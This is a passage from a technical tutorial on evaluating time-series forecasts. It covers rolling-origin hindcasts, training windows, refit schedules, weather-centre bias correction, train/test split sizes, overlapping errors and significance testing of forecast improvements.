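$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-H-T_0}{s}\right\rfloor+1=\left\lfloor\frac{730-7-365}{7}\right\rfloor+1=52$$

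and the hindcast gives 52 × 7 = 364 errors. Day 730 goes unused. To keep the newest data instead, the café's owner can count the origins back from the end of the series, as *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) does. The last origin would then be day 723 and the first day 366.

The next step is to average the errors by lead time. The table shows why, assuming that the café's sales have no weekly cycle and follow an AR(1) around their long-run average, with $\phi=0.8$ and a noise standard deviation of 10 items. It compares the theoretical RMSE of the naive forecast with that of always predicting the long-run average. With 52 errors in each row, the RMSEs from an actual hindcast would scatter around these values by roughly 10%.

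| Lead time (days) | Errors | Naive forecast | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 10.5 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 52 | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 52 | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 52 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 52 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 52 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 52 | 21.0 | 16.7 |
| All | 364 | 17.5 | 16.7 |

The long-run average has the lower pooled RMSE, but an owner who bakes each morning for the same day needs only the first row, where the naive forecast has a much lower error. Using the naive forecast for the first three days and the average for the other four would lower the pooled RMSE to 15.6.

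*Sliding simulation* (Makridakis, 1990) turned hindcasts over many past dates into a forecasting method. The method runs several models and picks one for each lead time by its out-of-sample accuracy. On 111 series from the first M competition, it beat the competition's best method by a large margin. With only 52 errors per lead time, some of the picks will be due to luck, so the forecaster's owner should choose on one set of origins and measure the error on later ones.

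### Expanding or sliding window

With an expanding window, the model trains on all the data up to the forecast origin, and with a sliding window, only on the most recent stretch. Economists call these the recursive and rolling schemes, which can be confusing because a rolling-origin evaluation can use either.

A sliding window is useful when the data drift. Suppose a shop forecasts daily sales with the plain average of its training data, the noise variance of those sales is 225, and a rival opened 60 days ago, cutting sales by 10 items a day. The average over all 400 days of data is 8.5 items too high, which adds about 73 to the expected squared error. An average over the last 60 days adds only about 4. If the rival had never opened, the long window would have added 0.6 and the short one still about 4, so in this example the short window adds little error even when there is no drift.

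That is because an average requires estimating only one number. A linear regression with $p$ coefficients fitted on $n$ days adds at least $p/n$ of the noise variance to its expected squared error. With 20 coefficients, this is about 5% for 400 days and at least a third for 60 days. A flexible model therefore needs a much longer window, so data from before the rival will stay in its window for longer.

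Hewamalage and colleagues consider the expanding window a good choice for short series. They expect the choice between expanding and sliding windows to make no difference to methods such as exponential smoothing, which give the distant past little weight. A sliding window may help machine-learning models that use only past values, since these don't account for the age of a training example. A hindcast can also start with an expanding window and switch to a sliding one once there is enough data.

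The window also determines what the average error describes. With an expanding window, the café's first model trains on 365 days and its last on 722, so the average mixes models of different quality. The difference in training length is much larger in *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026), which uses five origins spread over 1,818 days of South African wind data, with ten test days after each. The first model trains on 80 days, too few to contain a full cycle of seasons, and the last on 1,447. The evaluation has only 50 test days, and ten of them test the 80-day model, which nobody with five years of data would use.

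### Refitting the model or only feeding it new data

Tashman distinguished updating a model, which means feeding it new data as inputs, from recalibrating it, which means estimating its coefficients again. Tashman recommended recalibrating at each origin and using several test periods. Recalibrating at each origin is still the usual practice for small statistical models, where it takes a fraction of a second, but it can require too much computation for large machine-learning models.

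Skipping refits can do little harm. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, trained ten models, each on all the series at once, using 28,298 daily series from M5 and 15,053 weekly series from the VN1 competition. The refitting schedules ranged from a refit every week to a single fit for the whole year. Every schedule used the same test year, with an expanding training window and a forecast origin that moved forward one period at a time.

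Even with a single fit, the squared-error measure was less than 5% worse than with weekly refits. On the VN1 data, the measure improved when models were refitted less often. Forecasts of the range of possible sales worsened slightly more, by up to 5 or 6% on M5. Refitting monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, although the saving was much smaller for neural networks on the M5 data. Zanotti notes that demand in both datasets was fairly stable, so these results don't show how a model last fitted before a rival opened would perform.

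A hindcast estimates error best when it refits the model on the schedule the forecaster will follow in practice. If the supermarket refits every month, a test that fits the model only once, in December 2024, forecasts November 2025 with a model 11 months out of date and will overstate the error if sales drift. With the same drift, monthly refits in the test will understate the error if nobody will refit the model for a year in practice.

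The rule can also change which model ranks first. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) reports a reversal for forecasts of PM10, a type of particulate air pollution, at a single station in Elche, Spain. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, looked for reversals at 425 European stations. They compared a naive forecast, a seasonal statistical model and XGBoost in two tests. In both, the models forecast one to seven days ahead from the start of each month over the last two years of data. In one test, they fitted the models once, on the first 75% of the earlier history, and in the other they refitted them every month.

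At 35.3% of stations, the two tests had different winners at four or more of the seven lead times. For comparison, Monahan and da Silva changed small details within each test. Moving the monthly refit dates by 15 days changed the winner at 4.9% of stations, and moving the end of the single training period by one to three months changed it at 0.8%. The pattern was similar at 365 monitors in the United States.

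The single fit typically used data that ended 637 days before the test period, but Monahan and da Silva report that this gap was not the main reason the winners changed. Many of the changed winners were probably near ties. A significance test found a clear difference in accuracy at only 83 of the 425 stations, and the rankings moved more at the other 342. The choice of model may matter little at those stations, but declaring a winner in a paper after running only one of the tests would be claiming too much.

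### How far to move, and where to start

A step of one day gives the café 359 origins and 2,513 errors instead of 52 and 364. Zanotti chose a step of one to get as many evaluations as possible. The extra errors add less information than the same number of independent errors would, because forecasts from neighbouring origins cover mostly the same days. Refitting at every origin would also take seven times as much computing.

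A short step also yields several forecasts for the same day, which show how much the forecast changes as that day approaches. This matters to a manager who has already placed an order. To measure these changes, *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* replaces the single origin used in the M4 and M5 competitions with 13 origins for M4's monthly series and 15 for M5.

When forecast origins are seven days apart in daily data, each lead time always falls on the same weekday. All the café's origins are Saturdays, so the one-day error is measured only on Sundays and the seven-day error only on Saturdays. In the first shop's table of weekly sales, the naive forecast's largest error came six days ahead because that day was a Saturday, not because of the longer lead time.

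The household electricity study has this problem too. It forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses from 48 origins, seven days apart and all on Sundays, and scores the next day, the first week and the whole 30 days separately. Its next-day score therefore covers only Mondays, and might be different for a Friday or a weekend. This would be the right test for a utility that issued its forecasts every Sunday, but a step of eight days would be better for one that issued them daily. In the café's case, an eight-day step would give 45 origins, and each lead time would fall on every weekday six or seven times.

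Random origins, as in the repeated holdout that did well on non-stationary series, also keep the test dates from following a regular calendar pattern. They are convenient when each fit is slow, because the tester can draw as many as computing time allows. However, a few random dates may cluster and miss a whole season, and a second draw will give a different result. The tester should draw the dates once, save them and use them for every model.

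### What to freeze and what to record

The rule of testing only once applies to the whole run of origins. If someone sees a bad result for March 2023, changes a setting and reruns every origin, the new setting depends on something nobody knew before March 2023. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends choosing lags, input variables and penalties on an earlier development period, then freezing them before the final run. Retuning at each refit is also sound if it uses only the training data and the tuning procedure stays fixed.

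A hindcast also needs a frozen copy of its data. Monahan and da Silva used an archived copy of the European pollution measurements instead of the live service, because agencies correct old readings and add or remove stations. With the live service, two runs a month apart can differ even if the model hasn't changed.

For series that agencies revise, a single archived copy isn't enough, and the paper on data revisions says that outcomes need as much care as inputs. The tester has to decide in advance whether to score against the first published figure or a later one, such as the figure as it stood a year later. Under the second rule, the latest quarters have no outcome yet, and the paper recommends leaving them out rather than using the figures on the agency's website today.

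All models must also be scored on the same origins and lead times. If a model fails to produce a forecast for a difficult week and the averaging code skips the gap, the model's average score will look better than it should. Before scoring, the code for the electricity study checks that every model covers the same houses, origins and lead times.

Monahan and da Silva measured how much the ranking changed when they moved their refit dates, on a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 2 (complete reversal). In an early version, moving the dates also changed which days they scored, and the ranking changed by 0.72 on average. When they kept the scored days fixed, it changed by 0.23. Most of the apparent effect of the refit dates therefore came from scoring different days.

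It is worth storing one row for every forecast, with:

- the origin, the lead time and the date forecast
- the forecast, the outcome and the version of the data each came from
- the model version, its settings and the date of its last fit
- any origin the tester left out, and why

Anyone can later use these rows to recalculate the error by lead time, by month or with another error measure, without rerunning the models. For forecasts of dates still in the future, the data-revisions paper recommends a timestamp and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

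### How weather centres do it

Weather and climate services have run large hindcasts for decades. A weather centre runs the current version of its physical model of the atmosphere and ocean, unchanged, for every past date, whereas someone testing a sales model may refit it at each origin.

Forecasters run hindcasts because the model keeps changing. An archive of past live forecasts contains the errors of a series of older versions, while the forecaster wants to know the errors of the current one. *Creation of M-Climate*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains that the live forecasts from one version are far too few to judge its true performance.

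Each forecast is an ensemble, a set of runs that start from slightly different conditions and whose spread indicates the uncertainty. For its medium-range forecasts, ECMWF combines 11-run hindcasts from nine start dates around the current one in each of the last 20 years. That makes 1,980 simulated values for each place and lead time, which describe the model's own typical weather. For forecasts up to 46 days ahead, it uses three start dates, which gives 660 values.

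According to ECMWF, its seasonal system, SEAS5, has hindcasts for the 36 years from 1981 to 2016. Each hindcast has 25 runs, compared with 51 in the live forecasts. A research set, ECMWF's *Lower-resolution extended-range reforecasts for the period 1959-2023 (47R3)*, covers 65 years with a single model version, using four start dates a month and 11 runs per start date. That makes 3,120 start dates and more than 34,000 runs, which is feasible partly because of the coarser resolution.

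Hindcast ensembles are smaller than live ones to save computing, so the hindcast slightly overstates the live forecast's error. If the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble, the average of $M$ members has an expected squared error of $s^2(1+1/M)$, where $s^2$ is the variance between members. This is $1.09s^2$ for an 11-member hindcast and $1.02s^2$ for a 51-member live forecast, so the live squared error should be about 6.5% lower. In an upgrade planned for 2023, ECMWF raised the live ensemble for these longer forecasts to 101 members, which widens the difference to about 7.4%.

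### Correcting the model's bias by lead time

A climate model starts each forecast close to the observed state and then drifts towards its own preferred climate, which may be a degree too warm or too cold. The bias therefore depends on the lead time, and usually on the time of year. Forecasters estimate it from the hindcasts. For calendar month $m$ and lead time $h$, they subtract the average hindcast error:

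$$F^{\text{corrected}}=F-\left(\langle F\rangle_{m,h}-\langle O\rangle_{m}\right)$$

where $F$ is the forecast, $O$ is the observed value, and the angle brackets are averages over the hindcast years.

The score of the corrected hindcasts depends on which years are averaged to estimate the bias. Suppose the bias is constant and the errors in different years are independent with variance $s^2$. If the average covers $n$ years including the one being scored, the expected squared error is $s^2(1-1/n)$, because that year's own error helped set the correction. If the average leaves that year out, the expected squared error is $s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\right)$. For a new year corrected with the average of all $n$ years, it is $s^2(1+1/n)$. With 20 years, the three values are 0.95, 1.053 and 1.05 times $s^2$, so including the scored year understates the error by almost 10%, and leaving it out gives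 nearly the right answer.

Guidelines from the World Meteorological Organization, the UN weather agency, accordingly call it best practice to leave out the forecast being corrected when estimating the bias. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, quote this guideline and argue that it doesn't go far enough. The calculation above assumes a constant bias. If the bias changes over the decades, an average over the other years of the test period includes later years that no forecaster would have had, and it removes the new bias as well as the old one.

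They tested this on nine climate models' forecasts of sea surface temperature in the part of the tropical Pacific that scientists use to track El Niño, the warm phase of a natural cycle there, and La Niña, the cold phase. The test period was 1999–2016. They calculated the model averages in several ways:

- from all hindcasts in the test period
- from the test period without the scored year, or without up to seven years centred on it
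- from 1982–1998 only
- from a sliding 17-year window, or an expanding one, that ended before each forecast

For forecasts six months ahead, correcting with the test period's own average gave better scores than correcting with the earlier years' average for all but one model. For four of the models, forecasts corrected with the test period's average were closer to the observed temperature about 80% of the time. Leaving out seven years around the scored year barely changed this advantage. For one model, the forecasts corrected with earlier years were about 1 °C too warm on average, twice the 0.5 °C threshold that defines an El Niño.

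Two models also went from among the best under the test-period correction to among the worst under the correction from earlier years. So applying the same flawed correction to every model doesn't make the comparison fair. With corrections that a real forecaster could have made, the models were generally no better than a simple regression on the current month's temperature. The sliding and expanding windows did somewhat better than a fixed average from 1982–1998 because they followed the drift.

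Risbey and colleagues also swapped the two periods, scoring 1982–1998 with averages from 1999–2016. In the original order, the climate models beat the regression at forecasting the start of El Niño events. In the swapped order they only matched it, and for La Niña the pattern reversed. The models had drifted warmer in the later period, which helped them forecast warming events. The test period contained only about half a dozen forecasts of this kind, so Tashman's second objection still applies, even with 18 years of monthly origins.

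A service with short hindcasts has a reason to use all of them for bias correction, because an average over a few years is noisy. The remedy is to separate the correction of live forecasts from the scoring of hindcasts. For example, SEAS5 uses 1993–2016 for its bias correction. This is legitimate for live forecasts from 2017 on, because all of those years lie in the past. Using the same correction to score the 1993–2016 hindcasts would give them information from later years. According to Risbey and colleagues, much of the assessed value of seasonal forecasts to Australian farmers rests on hindcasts corrected in this way, so the farmers should expect less from the real forecasts.

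### Learned weather models and live tests

A physical model gets most of its structure from the laws of physics, so a centre can rerun the current version over almost any past year. Its developers may have tuned it with some of those years in mind, though. A learned weather model is trained on past weather, so if its training data include 2023, its hindcasts for 2023 are in-sample. Each test year therefore needs a version of the model trained only on data from before that year.

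Google DeepMind's download page *WeatherNext Cyclones* lists two versions of its tropical cyclone model. One was trained on data through 2023 and reproduces the published results for 2024. The other was trained on data through 2024 and ran live in the 2025 season. Together they amount to a rolling-origin evaluation with an expanding window and one refit a year. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind field were on average as good as those other leading models made more than a day later.

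Even with correct training dates, a hindcast can benefit from hindsight, because the developers may have chosen among designs after seeing how they did on recent storms. A live test removes this advantage because the forecasts are made before the outcomes are known. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) describes such a test for the 2026 hurricane season, using figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Through 6 September, DeepMind's model had the lowest error of any publicly available model for storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It beat the center's official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days. It had also beaten them at most lead times in 2025.

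The model's advantage depends on what the test measures. On storm strength, it only matched the official forecast, and the best results came from a method that combines several models and corrects their biases during the season. The model's early tracks for Hurricane Lowell, which later brushed Hawaii, also changed more from one forecast to the next than the official tracks did. Lowry explains that the center accepts slightly larger errors in exchange for forecasts that change gradually, because officials rely on them to order evacuations.

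Live tests are slow, and a season has few storms. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the model correctly forecast Hurricane Isaias's path toward the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana. That is impressive, but a single storm has the same weakness as a single forecast origin. The models also change between seasons, so a live record of several years mixes versions, the problem that led weather centres to run hindcasts.

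In live use, the European Centre's own learned model badly underestimated the strength of storms. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error in storm strength to a third of its previous size in hindcasts of the 2025 season. As of September, the correction applied only to the single-run version of the model, not to its ensemble. One season is a short test, and if the developers also fitted the correction to storms from 2025, the improvement on new storms will probably be smaller.

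## How much of the series to hold out

In a rolling-origin hindcast, the first origin determines how much of the series is held out. A later first origin leaves more data for training but fewer forecasts to score. If the training block is too short, the tested model will be worse than the final model fitted to the whole series, so the test overstates the error. The error estimate depends heavily on chance when the test block is too short.

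### The trade-off on 200 points

Take a series of 200 points and a linear regression with $k=10$ parameters. Suppose its one-step errors would be independent, with variance $\sigma^2$, if someone knew the true coefficients. Estimating the coefficients on $R$ training points adds about $k\sigma^2/R$, so the expected squared error is about

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{R}\right)$$

The forecaster will eventually be refit on all 200 points, which gives an expected error of $1.05\sigma^2$. Any test that trains on fewer points measures a larger expected error.

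The test is noisy because it averages only $P$ squared errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance $v$, each squared error has variance $2v^2$, so their average has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/P}$ relative to $v$.

| Split | Training points | Test points | Expected squared error | Overstates the final model's error by | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
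| 50/50 | 100 | 100 | $1.100\sigma^2$ | 4.8% | 14% |
| 80/20 | 160 | 40 | $1.063\sigma^2$ | 1.2% | 22% |
| 90/10 | 180 | 20 | $1.056\sigma^2$ | 0.5% | 32% |

These figures are for the mean squared error; the relative standard error of the RMSE is about half as large. In every row, the noise is much larger than the overstatement. With both included, the estimate is typically off by about 16% for the 50/50 split, 23% for 80/20 and 32% for 90/10. The best split for this small model has only about 90 training points, far fewer than most people would use.

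*Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (2015) supports the same conclusion for independent data. It mentions the usual advice to train on 70–80% of the data, then calculates how much higher the variance of the error estimate is than with the best split. With 24 data points, a squared-error loss and an estimate averaged over ten random splits, the variance was 17.3% higher when training on 75% of the data, 24.4% higher at 80%, and 88.6% higher at 90%.

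The answer changes for a model with 40 parameters, where the 80/20 split is clearly better. With that many parameters, $k/R$ is no longer a good approximation. If the inputs are normally distributed, the extra error is $k\sigma^2/(R-k-1)$, which for 100 training points is $0.68\sigma^2$, compared with $0.40\sigma^2$ under the approximation. The 50/50 split then overstates the final model's error by 34% and the 80/20 split by 7%.

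Refitting the model at each origin allows a longer test block with less overstatement of the error. If the 10-parameter regression starts with 100 points and refits after every new one, its average extra error is $10\sigma^2$ times the average of $1/R$ for $R$ from 100 to 199, or $0.07\sigma^2$. This reduces the overstatement from 4.8% to 1.9%.

Heavy-tailed errors need a longer test. The relative standard error becomes $\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/P}$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) reports values between 18 and 99 for the returns on twelve financial assets. If a forecaster's errors had tails like these, the test would need 8.5 to 49 times as many errors as it would if they were normally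 distributed to reach the same precision.

### Overlapping forecasts

Multi-step forecasts from neighbouring origins cover mostly the same days, so their errors tend to be similar. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, notes that even the best possible forecasts have $h$-step errors that are correlated at lags up to $h-1$.

Let $\gamma_j$ be the covariance between the squared errors from two origins $j$ steps apart. The variance of the average squared error over $P$ successive origins is

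$$\frac1P\left[\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac jP\right)\gamma_j\right]$$

On a random walk, the naive forecast's $h$-step errors from two origins $j$ steps apart share $h-j$ of their $h$ noise terms, so they have a correlation of $1-j/h$. For normally distributed errors, the correlation between the squares is the square of that, $(1-j/h)^2$. When $P$ is much larger than $h$, the factor $1-j/P$ hardly matters, and the $P$ overlapping errors are worth

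$$P_{\text{eff}}=\frac{P}{1+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}(1-j/h)^2}=\frac{3hP}{2h^2+1}$$

independent ones. For ten-step forecasts from 200 successive origins, the sum is 2.85 and the divisor is 6.7, so the effective number is about 30. The relative standard error is about 26%, not the 10% that 200 independent errors would give. Getting down to 10% would take 1,340 origins.

At long horizons $P_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $1.5P/h$. At most 20 of the 200 forecasts can be chosen without overlap, so scoring every origin gives about 50% more information than scoring every tenth one.

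The supermarket's test year has the same weakness, although it looks large by comparison. If sales behaved like a random walk, its 338 forecasts at a lead time of 28 days would carry about as much information as 18 independent errors, and their mean squared error would have a relative standard error of about 33%. Overlap reduces the effective number of errors much less when a series returns quickly to its average. For an AR(1) with $\phi=0.5$, the divisor is never more than 1.67, so 200 overlapping errors carry as much information as at least 120 independent ones.

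### Horizons, seasons and recent data

The forecast horizon matters more than any fixed percentage. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives 20% as the typical size of a test set, but adds that it should ideally be at least as long as the longest horizon, and SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) summarises the same advice. Someone who forecasts monthly sales a year ahead therefore needs at least 12 months of test data, even if that is a quarter of a four-year record. Twelve months is a bare minimum because it gives only one error at the longest lead time.

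The test block should preferably cover whole seasonal cycles. If the supermarket held out 20% of its seven years, the test would run from 8 August 2024 to 31 December 2025. August to December would appear twice and the other months once, so the Christmas period would count double. Holding out one full year (14% of the data) or two (29%) would be better. Khan and colleagues used a full year for their solar plant, where testing only in summer would give little information about accuracy in December.

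The training block also has to cover at least one full cycle of the longest season the model is meant to learn. With only one cycle, the model can't distinguish a yearly pattern from a one-time event. For the shop with 546 days, these requirements conflict. A full test year would leave 181 training days, ending on 29 June 2024, so the model would have to forecast December without having trained on one. An 80/20 split keeps December 2024 in the training block, but the test then runs only from 13 March to 29 June 2025. Neither split lets the owner measure the December error of a model trained on a previous December.

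*Hopformer* (2026), which introduces a neural network for forecasting, bases the split of its two sales datasets mainly on the seasons. The training block runs from January 2020 to mid-October 2021, the validation block lasts 77 days, and the test block covers almost all of 2022, a split of about 60/7/33 percent. The paper describes these dates as "our design, not a universal benchmark convention." The main weakness is that the validation block contains only autumn and Christmas, so the chosen settings may suit those months best.

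Researchers with only a short data history may give up time order altogether. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) used three years of weather data. To include every season in every block, it randomly assigned whole calendar dates, 85% to training, 10% to validation and 5% to testing. No forecast started after 17:00 UTC, so its targets fell on the same date. This removes the worst overlaps, but most test days still have training days on either side. Weather patterns often last longer than a day, so the measured error is probably somewhat too low. The wind-speed test set has about 223,000 samples, but they come from at most 55 or so dates, and the precision of the result depends more on the number of dates. Training on 2016–2017 and testing on 2018 would have covered every season in the right order, but would have left a third of the data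 out of training.

The test block should include the most recent data. If a rival shop opened in June, a test that ended in May would measure the forecaster's error under conditions that no longer exist.

### Where 80/20 and 7:1:2 come from

*Sample Observed Effects* (2021) gives two explanations for the 80/20 split. The first is the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that about 80% of effects come from 20% of causes, which is unrelated to forecast errors. The second is Isabelle Guyon's 1997 result that the share of data reserved for validation should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of adjustable parameters.

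Joseph (2022), in *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting*, derives a similar rule in which the best ratio of training to test data is $\sqrt p:1$, where $p$ is the number of parameters in a linear regression that explains the data well. This gives about 69/31 for 5 parameters, 76/24 for 10, exactly 80/20 for 16 and 90/10 for 81. So 70/30 and 80/20 are reasonable for small regressions, but they aren't right in general.

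The 76/24 split for 10 parameters is also far from the roughly 45/55 split that did best in the 200-point example, so the best split depends on what it is meant to optimise. Dubbs (2025), in *Test Set Sizing for the Ridge Regression*, looks for the split that brings the measured error closest to its theoretical value. For large training sets, this split depends almost entirely on the numbers of rows and features, and hardly at all on the strength of the penalty. None of these rules accounts for overlapping forecasts, seasons or drift.

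In long-horizon forecasting with neural networks, researchers adopted the split ratios along with the datasets. The best-known dataset, ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature), records the load and oil temperature of transformers in China. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2021 and used 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes this split as 6:2:2, uses 7:1:2 for its other datasets, and cites studies from 2021 and 2022 as the precedent.

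Current work still mostly follows these conventions, including the benchmark *MixBench-TS* (2026) and *DPAL* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) departs from them because it needs a large block of data to calibrate its uncertainty estimates. The benchmark *QuitoBench* (2026) splits every series on the same date, 28 July 2023, and that date determines the length of the test set.

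| Source | Training / validation / test |
|---|---|
| *DPAL*, October 2026 | 70/10/20 |
| *MixBench-TS*, September 2026 | 12/4/4 months for ETT, 70/10/20 for the other single-series datasets |
| *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, September 2026 | 40/40/20 |
| *Hopformer*, July 2026, sales data | about 60/7/33, by date |
| *QuitoBench*, March 2026 | 80/20 before the cut date, everything after it for testing |
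| *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, March 2026 | 70/15/15 |

The forecasting holdout in mlr-org's *Forecast Holdout Resampling*, part of an R package, trains on two thirds of the data by default.

Scores from different papers are comparable when the papers use the same split. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) trained on 16 months of one ETT dataset instead of the usual 12 and attributed differences in reported performance to the split. But a shared split can still be a poor choice. ETT's hourly series have 17,420 values, about 24 months, so the usual split of 12 months for training, four for validation and four for testing leaves the most recent four months unused. The training block covers only one yearly cycle, and the test block covers a third of one.

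The test is also short for the longest standard horizon, 720 hours. Four months contain about 2,160 origins with a complete 720-hour outcome, but if the errors behaved like those of a random walk, the ones at the longest lead time would be equivalent to about five independent errors per variable. *QuitoBench* has a similar problem, since its test block for hourly data has only 552 values, or 23 days. Its 1,290 test series all cover the same few weeks, so an unusual month could affect many of them at once.

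With a 7:1:2 split, the validation block is the smallest, although the researcher uses it to choose the model. In a 200-point series it has 20 points, which gives a relative standard error of 32% for each candidate. The differences between candidates are less noisy than that, because the candidates tend to make large errors at the same points. Setting data aside to choose a model also wastes information. The economist Francis Diebold's post *on inefficiency of pseudo out of sample* (2017) discusses research on how much. Bagging, which averages over models fitted to many resampled versions of the data, can recover a considerable part of the loss.

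### How long a test has to be to show an improvement

People often hold out data to show that a new model beats an old one, and this usually takes more test data than they expect. Ashley asked how long the validation period must be before a given reduction in mean squared error is significant at the 5% level. (Ashley's validation period is what the other sections call the test block.)

Ashley simulated only the errors of forecasting models, not the models themselves. The settings varied the length of the series, how strongly each error correlated with the previous one, and how strongly the two models' errors correlated with each other. For each setting, Ashley drew a million pairs of error series with equal true variances and recorded the ratio of their sample variances, which differed from 1 only by chance. An improvement measured on real forecasts counts as significant if its ratio is larger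 than 95% of these simulated ratios.

The table converts some of Ashley's ratios into the reduction in squared error that a new model would need.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Correlation with the previous error | 10 test points | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69% | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64% | 49% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 41% | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
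| 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% | 56% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 57% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 29% |

When two models miss the same points by similar amounts, most of the chance variation cancels out when they are compared, so a shorter test is enough to compare them. This is common because the biggest errors usually come from events neither model could predict. Autocorrelated errors make a longer test necessary.

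Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction in forecast error typically needs more than 100 test points to be statistically significant, and that far fewer than 40 are unlikely to be adequate. The paper counts an error ratio of 1.20 as a 20% improvement, which is a 17% reduction when measured the usual way, as a share of the larger error. An ordinary 20% reduction therefore needs slightly fewer points, and a little over 40 can be enough when the errors are highly correlated.

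Ashley compares forecasts of US stock-price growth over 96 quarters. A simple statistical model had a squared error 16% lower than a no-change forecast, and the two forecasts' errors had a correlation of 0.83. The Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasters' average losses, gave a p-value of 0.06, so 24 years of quarterly data were barely enough to detect this improvement. The model's 8% improvement over a constant-growth forecast had a p-value of 0.22.

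In another short test, two models forecast US wheat consumption over 16 quarters, and one had a squared error 19% lower than the other's, with a p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. Significance was possible with so few points because the models' errors had a correlation of 0.99. But both models made a huge error in the third quarter of 1996, and without that quarter the reduction was 15% and the median p-value was 0.08. Because the result depends on a single quarter, it isn't good evidence of how the models would compare over the next 16.

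### Trying several split points

Since no rule fixes the split, a researcher can try several and report the one that favours the new model. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how misleading this is. They compared a benchmark regression with a larger one that adds $q$ predictors, refitting both at every origin with an expanding window. If $\rho$ is the fraction of the data before the first origin, their test statistic is

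$$T(\rho)=\frac{\text{sum of the benchmark's squared errors}-\text{sum of the larger model's squared errors}}{\hat\sigma^2}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the larger model's errors. When one extra predictor is in fact useless, and the errors are well behaved, the statistic in a long series behaves like

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2-Z_2^2\right)+\log\rho$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The average of this is $\log\rho$, which is negative: about −0.69 for a split in the middle. That is the price of estimating a coefficient that should be zero, and it is the same cost that added $0.07\sigma^2$ per point to the 10-parameter regression.

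If the researcher fixes the split $\rho$ in advance, a 5% test wrongly favours a useless predictor 5% of the time. Hansen and Timmermann simulated a researcher who tries every split from 10% to 90% and reports the best result.

| Useless predictors added | False positives at a nominal 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 19.8% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 22.0% | 38.0% |

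Trying only the splits between 80% and 90% still produced a false positive more than 10% of the time. False positives are most likely with short test blocks, where a few lucky forecasts can decide the result. A predictor that really helps is easiest to detect with an early split, which leaves a long test block.

Hansen and Timmermann's later paper, *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2013), helps to explain this. A Wald statistic measures how far estimated coefficients are from zero relative to their uncertainty. The out-of-sample test statistic is in effect the Wald statistic for the whole sample minus the one for the initial training block, so a late split subtracts most of the evidence. If the relationship never changes, a test on the whole sample is more powerful than an out-of-sample test even with an early split. The main reason to test out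 of sample is that the relationship might change.

This advice applies to testing whether a predictor helps. A very early split is less suitable for estimating the final model's error, because the first forecasts come from models trained on little data.

To correct for the search, Hansen and Timmermann take the smallest p-value over all splits and compare it with a stricter threshold. For significance at the 5% level, that p-value has to be below 1.3% with one extra predictor and below 1.1% with two. Their table gives 0.1% for three or more, but this seems to be a mistake. In their simulations, a nominal 1% test gives false positives about 5.5% of the time in those cases, so the threshold should be just under 1%.

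They applied the correction to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. A model using the default spread, the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, beat a constant forecast with p-values below 5–10% if the test period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it began earlier or later. Its smallest p-value was 0.034, but the corrected value is above 0.10. A model using the dividend yield had a smallest p-value below 0.001 and remained significant after correction. The correction also matters when each researcher tries only one split, because the field as a whole may have tried many and published the successes.

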